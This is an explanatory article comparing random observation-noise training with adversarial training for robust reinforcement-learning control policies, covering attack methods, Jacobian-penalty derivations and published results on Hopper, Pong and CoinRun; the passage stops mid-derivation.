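# Random observation noise versus adversarial training for robust control policies

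## Perturbed observations, attacks and the two ways of training against them

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a *policy*, a rule that takes in an observation and puts out an action. The policy acts, its surroundings return a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which earned more become more likely. Most policies today are neural networks, in which a small, well-chosen change to the input can produce a large change in the output. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed that this weakness of image classifiers carries over to policies. They altered the images given to Atari-playing networks by at most 0.001 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that is lost when the picture is converted to an ordinary 8-bit image. In many cases the score fell by half or more.

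The weakness matters even where nobody is attacking. Cameras, gyroscopes and GPS receivers are always slightly off, and a policy trained only on exact readings may react badly to inexact ones. Adding random errors to the observations during training is a precaution that takes little extra computation. Adversarial training goes further by computing the errors that hurt the policy most and training on those. It is the standard defence against deliberate attack. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) lists it among the most widely adopted defences, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) lists it among the most widely studied. It also takes more computation and can go wrong. How often random errors would have worked as well depends a good deal on how one defines an error, an attack and equal performance.

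### A robot with one leg

Hopper is a simulated two-dimensional robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot, and its task is to hop forward without falling over. Researchers often use it because it is small enough to train on quickly and unstable enough that a policy's mistakes can make it fall. According to the *Hopper* page in the documentation of Gymnasium, the open-source library that distributes the simulator, the policy receives 11 numbers at each time step. Five are positions (the torso's height and angle, and the angles of the three joints), and six are velocities (the torso's forward and vertical speed, and the rates at which the torso and the joints are turning). The policy outputs three torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1.

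Each step covers 0.008 seconds of simulated time and gives a reward of 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. An *episode* is one run from the starting position. It ends when the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or otherwise after 1000 steps. The *return* is the total reward over the episode.

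Under these rules, a Hopper that stood still for all 1000 steps would collect a return of about 1000. One that hopped at a little over 2 metres per second to the end would collect about 3200, roughly what a policy achieves after ordinary training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. A return well under 1000 usually means the robot fell early.

### What a perturbation changes

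An *observation perturbation* is an error added to what the policy sees. Suppose Hopper's torso leans at 0.10 radians and the policy reads 0.13. The policy picks the torques it would pick at 0.13, but the simulator still computes the next state from 0.10, since nothing has pushed the robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built the formal model that most later work uses in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). Its main feature is that the policy acts on the false observation while the environment moves on from the true state. Their example is a car that hits a wall because it steers by a faulty GPS position.

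The error therefore does harm only by changing the policy's action. If the policy outputs the same torques at 0.13 as at 0.10, the error has no effect. Otherwise the robot applies the wrong torques, and its next true state will be worse than it might have been. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) separates this case from changes to the dynamics, such as a heavier leg, a slippery floor or a shove, which alter the robot's future whatever action the policy chooses. "Robust reinforcement learning" can refer to either case, and a policy that copes with a heavier leg may not cope with a bad gyroscope.

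Without a limit on the error the problem is trivial, because an attacker could hide the state from the policy completely. The limit is the *perturbation radius* ε, the largest error allowed at one time step, and defining it requires a way to measure the error's size. Let δ be the vector of the 11 errors. In the ℓ∞ norm the size of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so all 11 numbers can be wrong by up to ε at once. In the ℓ2 norm the size is the ordinary length √(δ₁² + … + δ₁₁²), so a large error in the torso angle leaves less room for error in the other readings.

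The same ε allows much larger perturbations in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2. An error of ε in all 11 numbers has ℓ2 length ε√11, about 3.3ε. To make the norms comparable, Huang and colleagues multiplied the ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the number of inputs. Their Atari policies took four images of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 inputs and a factor of 168. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) use the ℓ∞ ball in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* and note that most related research does too.

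Metres and radians per second have no common scale, so experiments on simulated robots usually normalise each reading, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, before applying ε. The usual radius for Hopper is 0.075 in ℓ∞, which allows a modest error in every reading at every step, up to about 7.5 per cent of that reading's standard deviation.

### The two objectives

Let s be the true state at a given step, ŝ the observation the policy π receives, r the reward, and E the average over many episodes. The two ways of training then have the following objectives.

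Noise training finds the policy π that maximises the expected total reward, E[sum of r], when the policy receives the observation ŝ = s + δ and δ is drawn from a fixed distribution D. Adversarial training finds the π that maximises the minimum of E[sum of r] over adversaries ν, where ŝ = ν(s) and ν(s) lies within ε of s for every s.

(Training algorithms usually discount later rewards slightly. Reported returns are plain sums.)

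D might be the uniform distribution between −ε and ε for each reading, or a bell curve with a chosen standard deviation. It is fixed before training begins and does not change as the policy develops. The symbol ν stands for a function that assigns a false observation to every true state, so it can report a tipping torso as upright in mid-air and then misreport the foot's speed on landing, if that combination brings the robot down. The minimum means that each candidate policy faces the function that is worst for that policy. Schott and colleagues write the general robustness problem as an average over perturbations whose distribution may or may not depend on the policy. A *noise-trained policy* is one whose training errors came from a distribution that does not depend on the policy.

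For any given policy, the worst-case return can be no higher than the average return under noise, provided the noise stays inside the radius. Gaussian noise does not, since with a standard deviation of 0.075, about a third of the errors in any one reading are larger than 0.075. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.075 has a standard deviation of only 0.043. Two policies trained with noise "at 0.075" may therefore have had quite different training, so anyone comparing them with an adversarially trained policy has to state which kind of noise they were trained on.

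Training also depends on choosing a suitable radius. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), overly aggressive attacks can make the task unsolvable, leaving the policy nothing to learn from, while weak attacks produce no meaningful robustness. Schott and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the set of perturbations is so large that the best policy gives every action the same probability in every state.

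### The two loops

Noise training changes one line of an ordinary training program. For Hopper it runs like this:

1. Read the true state and draw 11 random numbers from D.
2. Add them to the readings and let the policy choose its torques from the sum.
3. Advance the simulator from the true state, and store the noisy observation, the torques and the reward.
4. After a few thousand steps, update the policy with PPO or whatever algorithm was in use anyway, and start again.

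Training with random observation noise requires a random number generator and a choice of noise scale. In games with several players, it also requires choosing which players to perturb. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks one agent at random at each step, adds Gaussian noise only to that agent's observation, and compares the resulting policies with others trained against computed attacks.

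Adversarial training has to find the harmful errors first. The oldest method follows the loop above but calculates the perturbation instead of drawing it at random. It holds the policy fixed, uses the policy's gradients to work out which way to shift the observation, shifts it by up to ε, and then continues the loop. A gradient here is how much an output of the network would change for a small change in each input. Some implementations perturb the observation at every step, and others at only half of the steps.

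A second way trains the attacker as a policy in its own right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, call their version alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA:

1. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the policy on the adversary's false observations, collect a batch of steps and update the policy to earn more.
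2. Hold the policy fixed. Run the pair again, hand the adversary the negative of each reward, and update the adversary.
3. Repeat until the policy's return settles.

The loop needs a second network and a second learner with its own learning rates. It also needs fresh experience for both learners, which Nakanishi and colleagues estimate doubles the number of environment steps. The policy must learn from the false observations throughout. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on the true states instead, performance got worse.

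The third approach leaves the observations in the training episodes unchanged and adds a penalty to the objective. For each state visited, the algorithm searches for the observation within ε that would change the policy's action most, and the penalty grows with the size of that change. A weight κ sets how much the penalty counts against reward. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues introduced this method for PPO as SA-PPO, short for "state-adversarial" PPO. At the true observation, the change in action and its gradient are both zero, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. The algorithm therefore either adds random noise to its gradient steps or computes an upper bound on the change by replacing the network's nonlinear activation functions with linear bounds.

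All three count as adversarial training here. An *adversarially trained policy* is one trained either on errors meant to harm it or with a penalty computed from such errors.

### The attacks

An attack is a method for choosing the observation errors after training, when the policy is fixed. White-box attacks require access to the policy's weights, while black-box attacks require only running the policy and observing what it does.

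The *uniform random* attack draws each error independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. It requires no knowledge of the policy and does not depend on the robot's state. It serves as the baseline, and it matches the training condition of a policy trained on uniform noise at the same radius.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves each reading by the full ε in the direction that raises a chosen loss. If the gradient for two readings is 0.8 and −0.1, the errors are +ε and −ε, because only the signs matter. Huang and colleagues' loss measures how far the policy has moved from the action it currently ranks highest. They also gave an ℓ2 version, in which the errors are proportional to the gradient. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats the step several times with smaller moves and brings the result back within the radius if it falls outside. Mohan and colleagues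 use ten steps of ε/10 by default.

A *critic-based* attack tries to lower the return directly. Many training algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future return after a given action in a given state. The attack starts from the true observation and changes it through repeated gradient steps so that the policy's resulting action has as low an estimated value as possible in the true state. Its strength depends on how good the critic's estimates are. The attack is harder to apply to PPO because PPO's critic rates states, not actions, and an observation that looks like a bad state may not lead the policy to a bad action.

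*Maximal action difference* (MAD) does not use the critic. It searches within the radius for the observation that moves the policy's distribution of actions furthest from its distribution under the true observation. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a policy like Hopper's, whose torques vary randomly around a computed mean, this is determined by the distance between the two means, scaled by the spread. The attack does not account for whether the changed action reduces the reward.

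*Robust Sarsa* (RS) also uses a critic, but trains a new one for the attack. The attacker watches the fixed policy run and learns to estimate the value of each action with the Sarsa method. A penalty keeps the estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because an unstable estimate gives useless directions for perturbing the observation. The attack then proceeds like the critic-based one. RS has its own settings, and the 2021 experiments trained 30 value functions per policy and kept the most damaging one.

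The *learned adversary* is the attacker half of ATLA, applied to a finished policy. This network reads the true state and proposes an error, which is clipped to the radius. It learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. It treats the policy as part of the environment, so it doesn't need the policy's gradients. But it needs many episodes and a lot of tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 adversaries against each policy they tested. Unlike MAD and FGSM, which consider one step at a time, the learned adversary learns from whole episodes, so it can accept less damage now to cause more later.

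### When noise training counts as a match

The *attacked return* of a policy is its total reward per episode under a named attack at a stated radius. The *worst-of-attacks return* is the lowest attacked return over all the attacks tried. It is optimistic because an untried attack may reduce the return further. Testing only a few weak attacks therefore makes every policy look more robust than it is, and the results of some comparisons depend on which attacks are included.

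A noise-trained policy *matches* an adversarially trained one when their worst-of-attacks returns differ by no more than the spread over seeds and their *clean returns*, the returns with no perturbation, are similar. (A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so training with different seeds gives different policies.) Both policies have to face the same attacks at the same radius in the same norm, and the attacker has to compute its errors afresh for each. Huang and colleagues found that errors computed against another policy still do some damage, but less than errors computed against the policy being attacked.

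The 2021 experiments don't report how much the return under attack varies between training seeds. Ordinary PPO on Hopper, for example, has a clean return of 3167 and a worst-of-attacks return of 636 ± 9, but the 9 describes variation over 50 episodes of one policy. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each method, ranked them with the random, critic-based, MAD and RS attacks, and then ran the learned adversary against the median policy only. This is a good way to avoid reporting a lucky run, and more than most papers do. But the final figure still has no spread over seeds, so a difference of a hundred points or so between two methods could be chance. Comparing results across papers is harder still. Mohan and colleagues complain that attack settings, radii and metrics vary so much between studies that robustness claims are often hard to reproduce or compare.

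The definition of robustness should include clean return, because a policy that earns almost nothing without an attack has little to lose under one. In the 2020 paper, a baseline PPO policy for Hopper trained under a critic-based attack at every step had a clean return of 6.1 and a worst-of-attacks return of 3.6. Ordinary PPO had a clean return of 3168 and a worst-of-attacks return of about 734. The attack-trained policy can barely stand, yet it looks more robust if we measure points lost or the share of clean return that survives (59 per cent against 23). Training against a critic-based attack does not always ruin clean return. A Hopper policy trained this way in the 2021 experiments had a clean return of 2755, although its worst-of-attacks return of 291 was still below that of ordinary PPO.

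HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner tested at a radius of 0.15, is a less extreme case. In the 2021 results, the SA-PPO penalty raised its worst-of-attacks return from −660 (the robot running backwards) to 3028 but lowered its clean return from 7117 to 3632. The penalised policy is the better choice under constant attack. Over a mixture of clean and attacked episodes, it has the higher average return only if nearly half or more of the episodes are under the worst attack. Calculating that threshold requires the clean returns as well as the attacked ones.

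## The case for training on random noise

The SA-PPO penalty makes a policy's action change less when its observation changes. Random noise should have a similar effect with far less computation. If Hopper's torso leans at 0.10 radians but the reading could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.13, the policy gets more reward from torques that suit the whole range, so training pushes it towards torques that vary gradually with the readings. If the action hardly changes, an attacker can do little by altering the readings.

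If this is right, noise training protects even against attacks that nobody anticipated during training. The trainer doesn't have to pick an attack, differentiate the network with respect to its inputs or run a second learner. The extra work of adversarial training would then be worthwhile only if the resulting policy outperformed a noise-trained one, rather than just an undefended one.

### How noise becomes a penalty on sensitivity

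Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the effect for networks that learn from examples with known answers. (Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty on a function's derivatives to the error.) Suppose Hopper's policy had to copy an expert, so that each observation s came with target torques t. Let μ(s) be the three torques the policy computes and ‖μ(s) − t‖² the squared error. Now add Gaussian noise δ to the observation, with 11 independent entries of mean zero and variance σ². For small δ, the k-th torque becomes

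μₖ(s + δ) ≈ μₖ(s) + Jₖδ + ½ δᵀHₖδ.

Here Jₖ is the k-th row of the *Jacobian* J, a table with 3 rows and 11 columns. Each entry gives the change in one torque per unit change in one reading. The matrix Hₖ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the entries of Jₖ change with the readings.

Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single δ vanish because the noise has mean zero. A product of two different entries of δ also averages to zero, while the square of any entry averages to σ². Up to terms of order σ⁴, that leaves

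E‖μ(s + δ) − t‖² ≈ ‖μ(s) − t‖² + σ²‖J‖²_F + σ² Σₖ (μₖ(s) − tₖ) tr Hₖ,

where ‖J‖²_F, the squared *Frobenius norm*, is the sum of the squares of all 33 entries of J, and tr Hₖ is the sum of the diagonal entries of Hₖ.

The last term is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop's main result is that it drops out at the minimum. Without noise, the best network outputs the average target for each observation, if it is flexible enough. Small noise moves the best network away from that average by order σ², and the last term carries another factor of σ², so it shrinks to order σ⁴. This holds even when individual targets lie far from their average. The loss is then the ordinary squared error plus a penalty of σ²‖J‖²_F.

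Bishop puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, which also halves the penalty. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) has the same halved penalty and adds similar terms for noise injected into the hidden layers. For a network that outputs probabilities, such as an Atari policy choosing between buttons, the analogous loss is cross-entropy. Bishop's penalty then divides each squared sensitivity by y(1 − y), where y is the output probability.

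If a policy computes one torque from two readings, with sensitivities of 0.8 and −0.1, the squared Frobenius norm is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, so noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.0065 to the average loss. If training halves both sensitivities, the added loss falls to about 0.0016. Training allows more error on the targets wherever that error is smaller than the resulting reduction in the added loss.

### What a smaller Jacobian does to an attacker

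An ℓ2 attacker may choose any δ of length up to ε. To first order the torques shift by Jδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift in each torque is at most ε times the length of that torque's row in J. Squaring these limits and adding them up gives

‖Jδ‖ ≤ ε‖J‖_F.

In the two-reading example, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can shift the torque by at most 0.1 × √0.65, or about 0.081, and does so by changing the readings in proportion to 0.8 and −0.1. With several torques the bound is slightly loose, because the exact limit is ε times the largest singular value of J, the greatest factor by which J stretches any error. For Hopper, the Frobenius norm is at most √3, or about 1.7, times that value, because J has only three rows. Noise training therefore can't reduce the Frobenius norm very far without reducing the worst case too. For an ℓ∞ attacker with the same ε, Hopper's bound is √11 times larger,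 and this factor grows with the number of inputs.

Researchers who want smooth or robust control now often limit the same quantity directly. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how much observation noise contributes to changes in the action. The bound is the norm of the policy's Jacobian times the rate at which the noise changes, and the paper describes several earlier methods as attempts to lower it. *RobustVLA* (2025) trains robot models that act on images and instructions, and penalises the squared gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the observation, up to a cap. For a policy like Hopper's, with Gaussian torques of standard deviation τ around the mean, the squared gradient before the cap averages ‖J‖²_F/τ², which is Bishop's penalty with a different coefficient. Computing it requires input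 gradients, which noise training does not need.

There is some direct evidence that noise lowers the Jacobian in practice. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) compares world models (networks that predict the consequences of an agent's actions) trained with and without Gaussian noise on the inputs. The noise-trained version was less sensitive in every task, whether sensitivity was estimated from derivatives or from small finite changes. These measurements apply only near the inputs tested, as the paper cautions, and a world model is not a policy. Still, the effect is in the direction Bishop's derivation predicts.

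A small shift in the action must also cause only a small loss of return. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) argues that this holds in smooth environments, where similar states and actions lead to similar outcomes. It proves that such an environment always has a smooth policy whose return is arbitrarily close to optimal, and derives robustness to observation errors from the policy's smoothness. Hopper is only partly smooth, since landing a moment early or late can make it fall.

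### Where the derivation stops holding

The Taylor expansion assumes small noise. With large noise, different true states can produce the same noisy observation, and the network minimizes squared loss by outputting the average of their targets. Suppose the right torque is −1 below a certain lean and +1 above it, with true leans spread evenly around the switch point. Training with noise of standard deviation 0.075 makes the best response rise gradually from −1 to +1 instead of jumping. An error of 0.075 at the switch point then moves the torque from 0 to about 0.68, whereas without noise in training a tiny error could flip it from −1 to +1. So noise can still help where the expansion fails, but an attacker can still change the torque substantially, and the policy now applies weak torques near the switch point, where the robot needs strong ones.

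*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports that perturbing the observations in the first step of two-step robot policies made performance worse, because it introduced conflicts into the training data. It was hard to choose noise levels that kept different observations from overlapping, and training became unstable.

The kind of noise also matters. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) conclude from an analysis of image models that impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, approximates a Jacobian penalty, while Gaussian noise acts as a penalty on curvature. The Gaussian result may still be consistent with Bishop's. Averaging any smooth loss over small Gaussian noise adds σ²/2 times the trace of the loss's second-derivative matrix, a measure of curvature. That term reduces to Bishop's penalty for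 a squared loss at its minimum, but not necessarily for other losses or for a network still far from its targets.

Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, raise a different difficulty. Real inputs, such as the frames of a game, lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise is almost perpendicular to that surface, so it produces examples unlike any the network will meet. Keeping the noise on the surface gave them better generalisation when the surface was strongly curved. But this could backfire as a defence against attack, because their derivation shows that noise along the surface penalises only sensitivity along it, and an attacker can choose perturbations within an ε-ball that leave the surface.

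Reinforcement learning departs further from Bishop's setting because it has no target torques, but part of the derivation still holds for a single step. Let a* be the best torques in state s, and suppose that choosing a instead lowers the value by ½(a − a*)ᵀC(a − a*), where the matrix C weights each kind of error by the reward it loses. A policy that outputs a* at the true state then loses ½σ² tr(JᵀCJ) on average when its reading is noisy. This is the Jacobian penalty again, with sensitivity weighted by lost reward, which arguably suits the purpose better than Bishop's equal weights. If there is a critic, it does learn from a squared loss, and *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) applies Bishop's result to it. Small noise on the critic's action input acts as a penalty of σ² times the squared gradient of the critic's estimate with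 respect to that action.

Over a whole episode, the policy has other ways to cope with noise, such as changing its route. Hopper might take shorter hops and stay more upright, so that a wrong torque no longer tips it over. That could also help against an attacker, even with J unchanged.

A policy with memory can also learn to filter out random noise. With uniform noise at a radius of 0.075, averaging nine successive readings of a slowly changing quantity cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.043 to about 0.014. But if an attacker shifts all nine readings by +0.075, the average is also off by 0.075. The filter therefore earns a high return in noise training but gives no protection against a constant error.

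### Random and adversarial errors in one equation

*Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) treats both kinds of error in a single model, the State-Noisy Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of the next state. The noisy version adds a mechanism N(ŝ | s), the probability that the policy sees ŝ when the true state is s. Combining this mechanism with the policy π gives

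π_N(a | s) = Σ_ŝ N(ŝ | s) π(a | ŝ).

This merged policy acts on the true state. Running π with the noise and running π_N without it produce the same actions with the same probabilities, so they earn the same return. The expected return V from state s then satisfies the usual Bellman equation, in which γ is the discount on later rewards:

V(s) = Σₐ π_N(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

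For random noise N is fixed, and for an adversary N is whichever permitted mechanism makes V smallest.

The model helps explain why noise training is easy to run. While N stays fixed, evaluating a policy under noise is the same kind of problem as evaluating it without noise. The paper proves that the value updates still converge for distributional methods, which learn the whole distribution of returns rather than just the average. In adversarial training, N changes whenever the policy does, so each learner's problem keeps changing.

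The equation doesn't show, though, that the best policy for one fixed N will do well under the worst N. The paper's main experiments don't test this either, because they train and measure each method under the same noise. They test whether agents can learn at all from noisy observations, and the paper warns that such errors can make an agent collapse during training. Random noise takes little compute, but too much of it can still ruin a training run.

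### Retraining a Pong player

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) includes an early test of whether training on random noise also protects a policy against adversarial attacks. Kos and Song trained a policy to play Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, from grey images of 42 by 42 pixels. They used A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of the game run in parallel and update one shared network, and trained the policy until it played optimally on clean images.

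They first measured how much each kind of error harmed this undefended policy. Random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and β for each pixel, made little difference up to β = 0.02 but badly damaged play at β = 0.05 and above. FGSM succeeded at the much smaller radii of 0.001 and 0.005.

Kos and Song then continued training policies with a perturbation in every frame, using either random noise with β at 0.05 or 0.1, or FGSM at a radius of 0.001 or 0.005. Once a policy played well again, they froze it and attacked it with FGSM at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. Both kinds of retraining could make a policy resilient if the training perturbations were large enough. Random noise could do this without any FGSM perturbations in training. Policies retrained on FGSM also withstood attacks at radii well above and below the one used in training. Kos and Song thought FGSM retraining might be more effective, and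 they called the results preliminary.

This result is encouraging for the case for noise, but it's a loose test of Bishop's mechanism. Bishop's derivation needs noise with a mean of zero, whereas noise between 0 and β brightens every image by β/2 on average. The noise was also large. At β = 0.1, it could change a pixel by 10 to 100 times the radius of the later attacks. The definition of a match allows this because only the test radius has to be equal, and a free choice of noise scale is one of the method's advantages. But the task has to tolerate such noise, and Pong, with a bright ball on a plain background, may tolerate more than most.

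Kos and Song also checked directly whether retraining smoothed the policy. They altered a single frame by varying amounts along the FGSM direction and a random perpendicular direction, and plotted the policy's choice of action across the resulting plane of images. At each point they sampled the policy seven times and coloured the point by the most common action. The plot for the undefended policy was a patchwork in which small changes to the image switched the action. Retraining on noise or on FGSM did not make the plot smoother, and if anything the patches became smaller. Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects, but the patchwork remained after Kos and Song merged the duplicates.

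This counts against lower sensitivity as the explanation for the resilience, although the plots may exaggerate how sensitive the policy is. When the ball is far away, several actions are about equally good, and if their probabilities are nearly equal, the most common of seven draws will vary from point to point by chance. That is plausible, but it assumes the probabilities were nearly equal in that frame. The resilience may equally have come from a change in how the policy plays.

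In another experiment, they computed a new FGSM perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it for the frames in between. This attack worked as well as one that computed a new perturbation for every frame. A filter for random noise fails to remove an error that stays the same from frame to frame. They also tried attacking only when the policy's own value estimate was high, which in Pong means that it is close to scoring. Perturbing about 120 frames per episode this way did far more damage than perturbing 125 evenly spaced frames. Noise training lowers the policy's average sensitivity over the states it visits, but the policy can still be sensitive in a few states where a mistake does a lot of harm.

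### Random layers in place of random pixels

In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a more structured kind of randomness. They wanted a policy that copes with unfamiliar backgrounds and textures, and tested resistance to attack as a side benefit. Before each image reaches the policy, it passes through an extra convolutional layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures but leaves the layout recognisable. Training redraws the weights at every iteration and leaves the image unaltered one time in ten. A second term in the loss penalises the squared distance between the policy's internal features for the clean and altered images.

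They then attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.01 in the training environments. CoinRun is a platform game scored by the percentage of levels completed, and the DeepMind Lab task is a maze scored by points for collecting objects.

| Task | PPO, clean | PPO, attacked | Random layer, clean | Random layer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, small | 100 | 61.5 | 100 | 88.0 |
| CoinRun, large | 96.2 | 77.4 | 99.6 | 84.4 |
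| DeepMind Lab | 352.5 | 163.5 | 368.0 | 184.0 |

The score under attack rose in all three tasks, and the clean score never fell. But the size of the benefit varied a lot. In small CoinRun, the loss under attack dropped from 38.5 per cent to 12 per cent, while in DeepMind Lab it dropped only from 53.6 per cent to 50 per cent. Lee and colleagues give no spread over runs for these figures, so the Lab difference could be due to chance.

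This counts as noise training because the random layer never depends on the policy. It isn't pure noise training, though, because the feature penalty directly rewards insensitivity and could account for part of the gain. At deployment, the policy also averages its decisions over ten random layers, and noise at deployment has its own effects. The test shows an improvement over plain PPO, but it didn't include an adversarially trained policy, so it doesn't show whether the method matches adversarial training.

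### One weak attack

Both of these tests relied on FGSM, which takes a single step along the slope at the true observation. Noise training should flatten that slope, so FGSM is one of the attacks it should resist best. But a policy can be flat at the true observation and steep nearby, where an attack with several steps would find the weakness. Kos and Song warned that their retrained policies might still be vulnerable to attacks based on optimisation, but added that such attacks were often too slow to use against an agent in the middle of a game. That is less reassuring now, because a learned adversary is trained in advance and then needs only one pass through a network per time step.

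Bishop's penalty is relevant to attacks in general, not only FGSM. At a small enough radius, any attack's effect on the policy's output depends on the same Jacobian, and ε‖J‖_F bounds that effect however strong the attack is. Whether the usual test radii are small enough and how far noise training lowers the norm in a policy are empirical questions. Both could be measured on finished policies without running any attack.

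Later evidence on stronger attacks is less favourable to noise, though it comes from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which perturbs actions rather than observations. Policies trained with PPO on random noise improved only a little, and unevenly across tasks and adversaries. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, noise helped against two computed attacks but slowed learning and left the policy worse than ordinary PPO under other perturbations. In one task, a noise-trained policy built on another algorithm, TD3, scored 11,167 undisturbed, 10,485 under random errors and 2,902 under the most damaging attack, so testing it with random errors alone would have made it look safe. However, an error added after the policy has chosen its action doesn't pass through the policy's Jacobian, so Bishop's mechanism could not have helped at the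 step when the error occurred.

Supporters of random noise can also point out that adversarial training sometimes fails outright. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that it can degrade a deep Q-learning agent, which learns a value for each action, until the agent no longer learns the game. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that naively applying adversarial training from image classification was ineffective on many tasks. A noise-trained policy with modest protection is more useful than an adversarially trained one that cannot play. Researchers proposing a new defence should therefore at least compare it with a noise-trained policy, tuning the noise scale as carefully as their own settings.

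## The case for training against the worst perturbation

A policy can earn a high average return under noise even though some observations inside the permitted radius make it fall. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the perturbations allowed at ε = 0.075 makes Hopper fall, whatever state it is in, and the rest have no effect. Under uniform noise the robot then falls about once in 10,000 steps. An episode lasts at most 1000 steps, so about nine episodes in ten finish without a fall, and the average return drops by 5 per cent, from 3200 to about 3050. An attacker who knows the harmful perturbations can end every episode at the first step.

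If a fraction p of perturbations each reduce return by L points and the rest don't reduce it, a noisy step lowers return by pL on average. A small average loss therefore means that pL is small, but L can still be very large if p is small.

Noise training penalises such a fault only weakly. Zhang and colleagues trained their 2020 Hopper policies for 2 million steps, which would include about 200 of these falls. Removing the fault would gain about 150 points per episode, but the return of their ordinary PPO policy varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 542. If only one perturbation in 10 million is harmful, training has an 82 per cent chance of never including a harmful one.

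Rare errors can matter even without an attacker. Hopper takes a step every 0.008 seconds, and a robot running continuously at that rate would take 10 million steps in about 22 hours. Ordinary sensor noise would therefore produce the one-in-10-million error about once a day, although training probably never included it.

Harmful errors can also come in sequences. If a fall requires three particular errors on three successive steps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance, random noise produces the sequence about once in a million steps, whereas an attacker can produce it in three.

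These examples assume that nearly all perturbations are harmless and a few are disastrous. The main argument for noise training is that it makes sudden jumps in the network's output less likely. But the danger can also come from the task itself. Zhang and colleagues (2021) show this on a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The policy is a table listing one move per cell, so there is no network to smooth. With exact readings, it walks straight to the target. An adversary that can report any neighbouring cell instead of the true one can make it walk into a trap repeatedly. Noise training might teach the policy to stay further from the traps, but only as far as is worthwhile given the average error.

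Control engineers met a similar problem decades earlier. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is optimal for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. When the state is measured exactly, the corresponding controller has guaranteed stability margins, and it stays stable even if the actuators respond at just over half the intended strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such guarantee exists when the readings are noisy. In its example, a system with two state variables, an arbitrarily small error in actuator strength can make the optimal controller unstable. This result helped to motivate H-infinity control, which designs for the worst disturbance of a given size. The parallel is loose, because Doyle's margins concern errors in the model of the system rather than in its readings. Doyle also suggested that designing the controller's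 filter for fictitious extra noise might restore some robustness, which is close to the idea behind noise training.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The 2020 paper's formal model, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP), extends the usual states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities with a set B(s) for each true state s. B(s) contains the observations that the adversary may substitute for s. For Hopper, these are all the observations within ε of s.

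For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value V(s) is the lowest expected return, with later rewards discounted by γ, that any permitted adversary can force from state s. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

R is the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a. Under random noise, an average over ŝ replaces the minimum. An observation with a chance of one in 10,000 has a weight of one ten-thousandth in that average, but it determines the minimum if it is the most harmful. The V(s′) on the right is also a worst-case value, so the equation accounts for attacks at later steps.

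Zhang and colleagues prove that this equation can be solved by starting with any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge to the worst-case value. This works directly for a small table of states, but Hopper's states are continuous, so its worst-case value has to be estimated.

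The best attack on a fixed policy is also the solution of an ordinary Markov decision process. From the attacker's side the fixed policy is part of the environment, so choosing the observation ŝ in state s leads to s′ with probability

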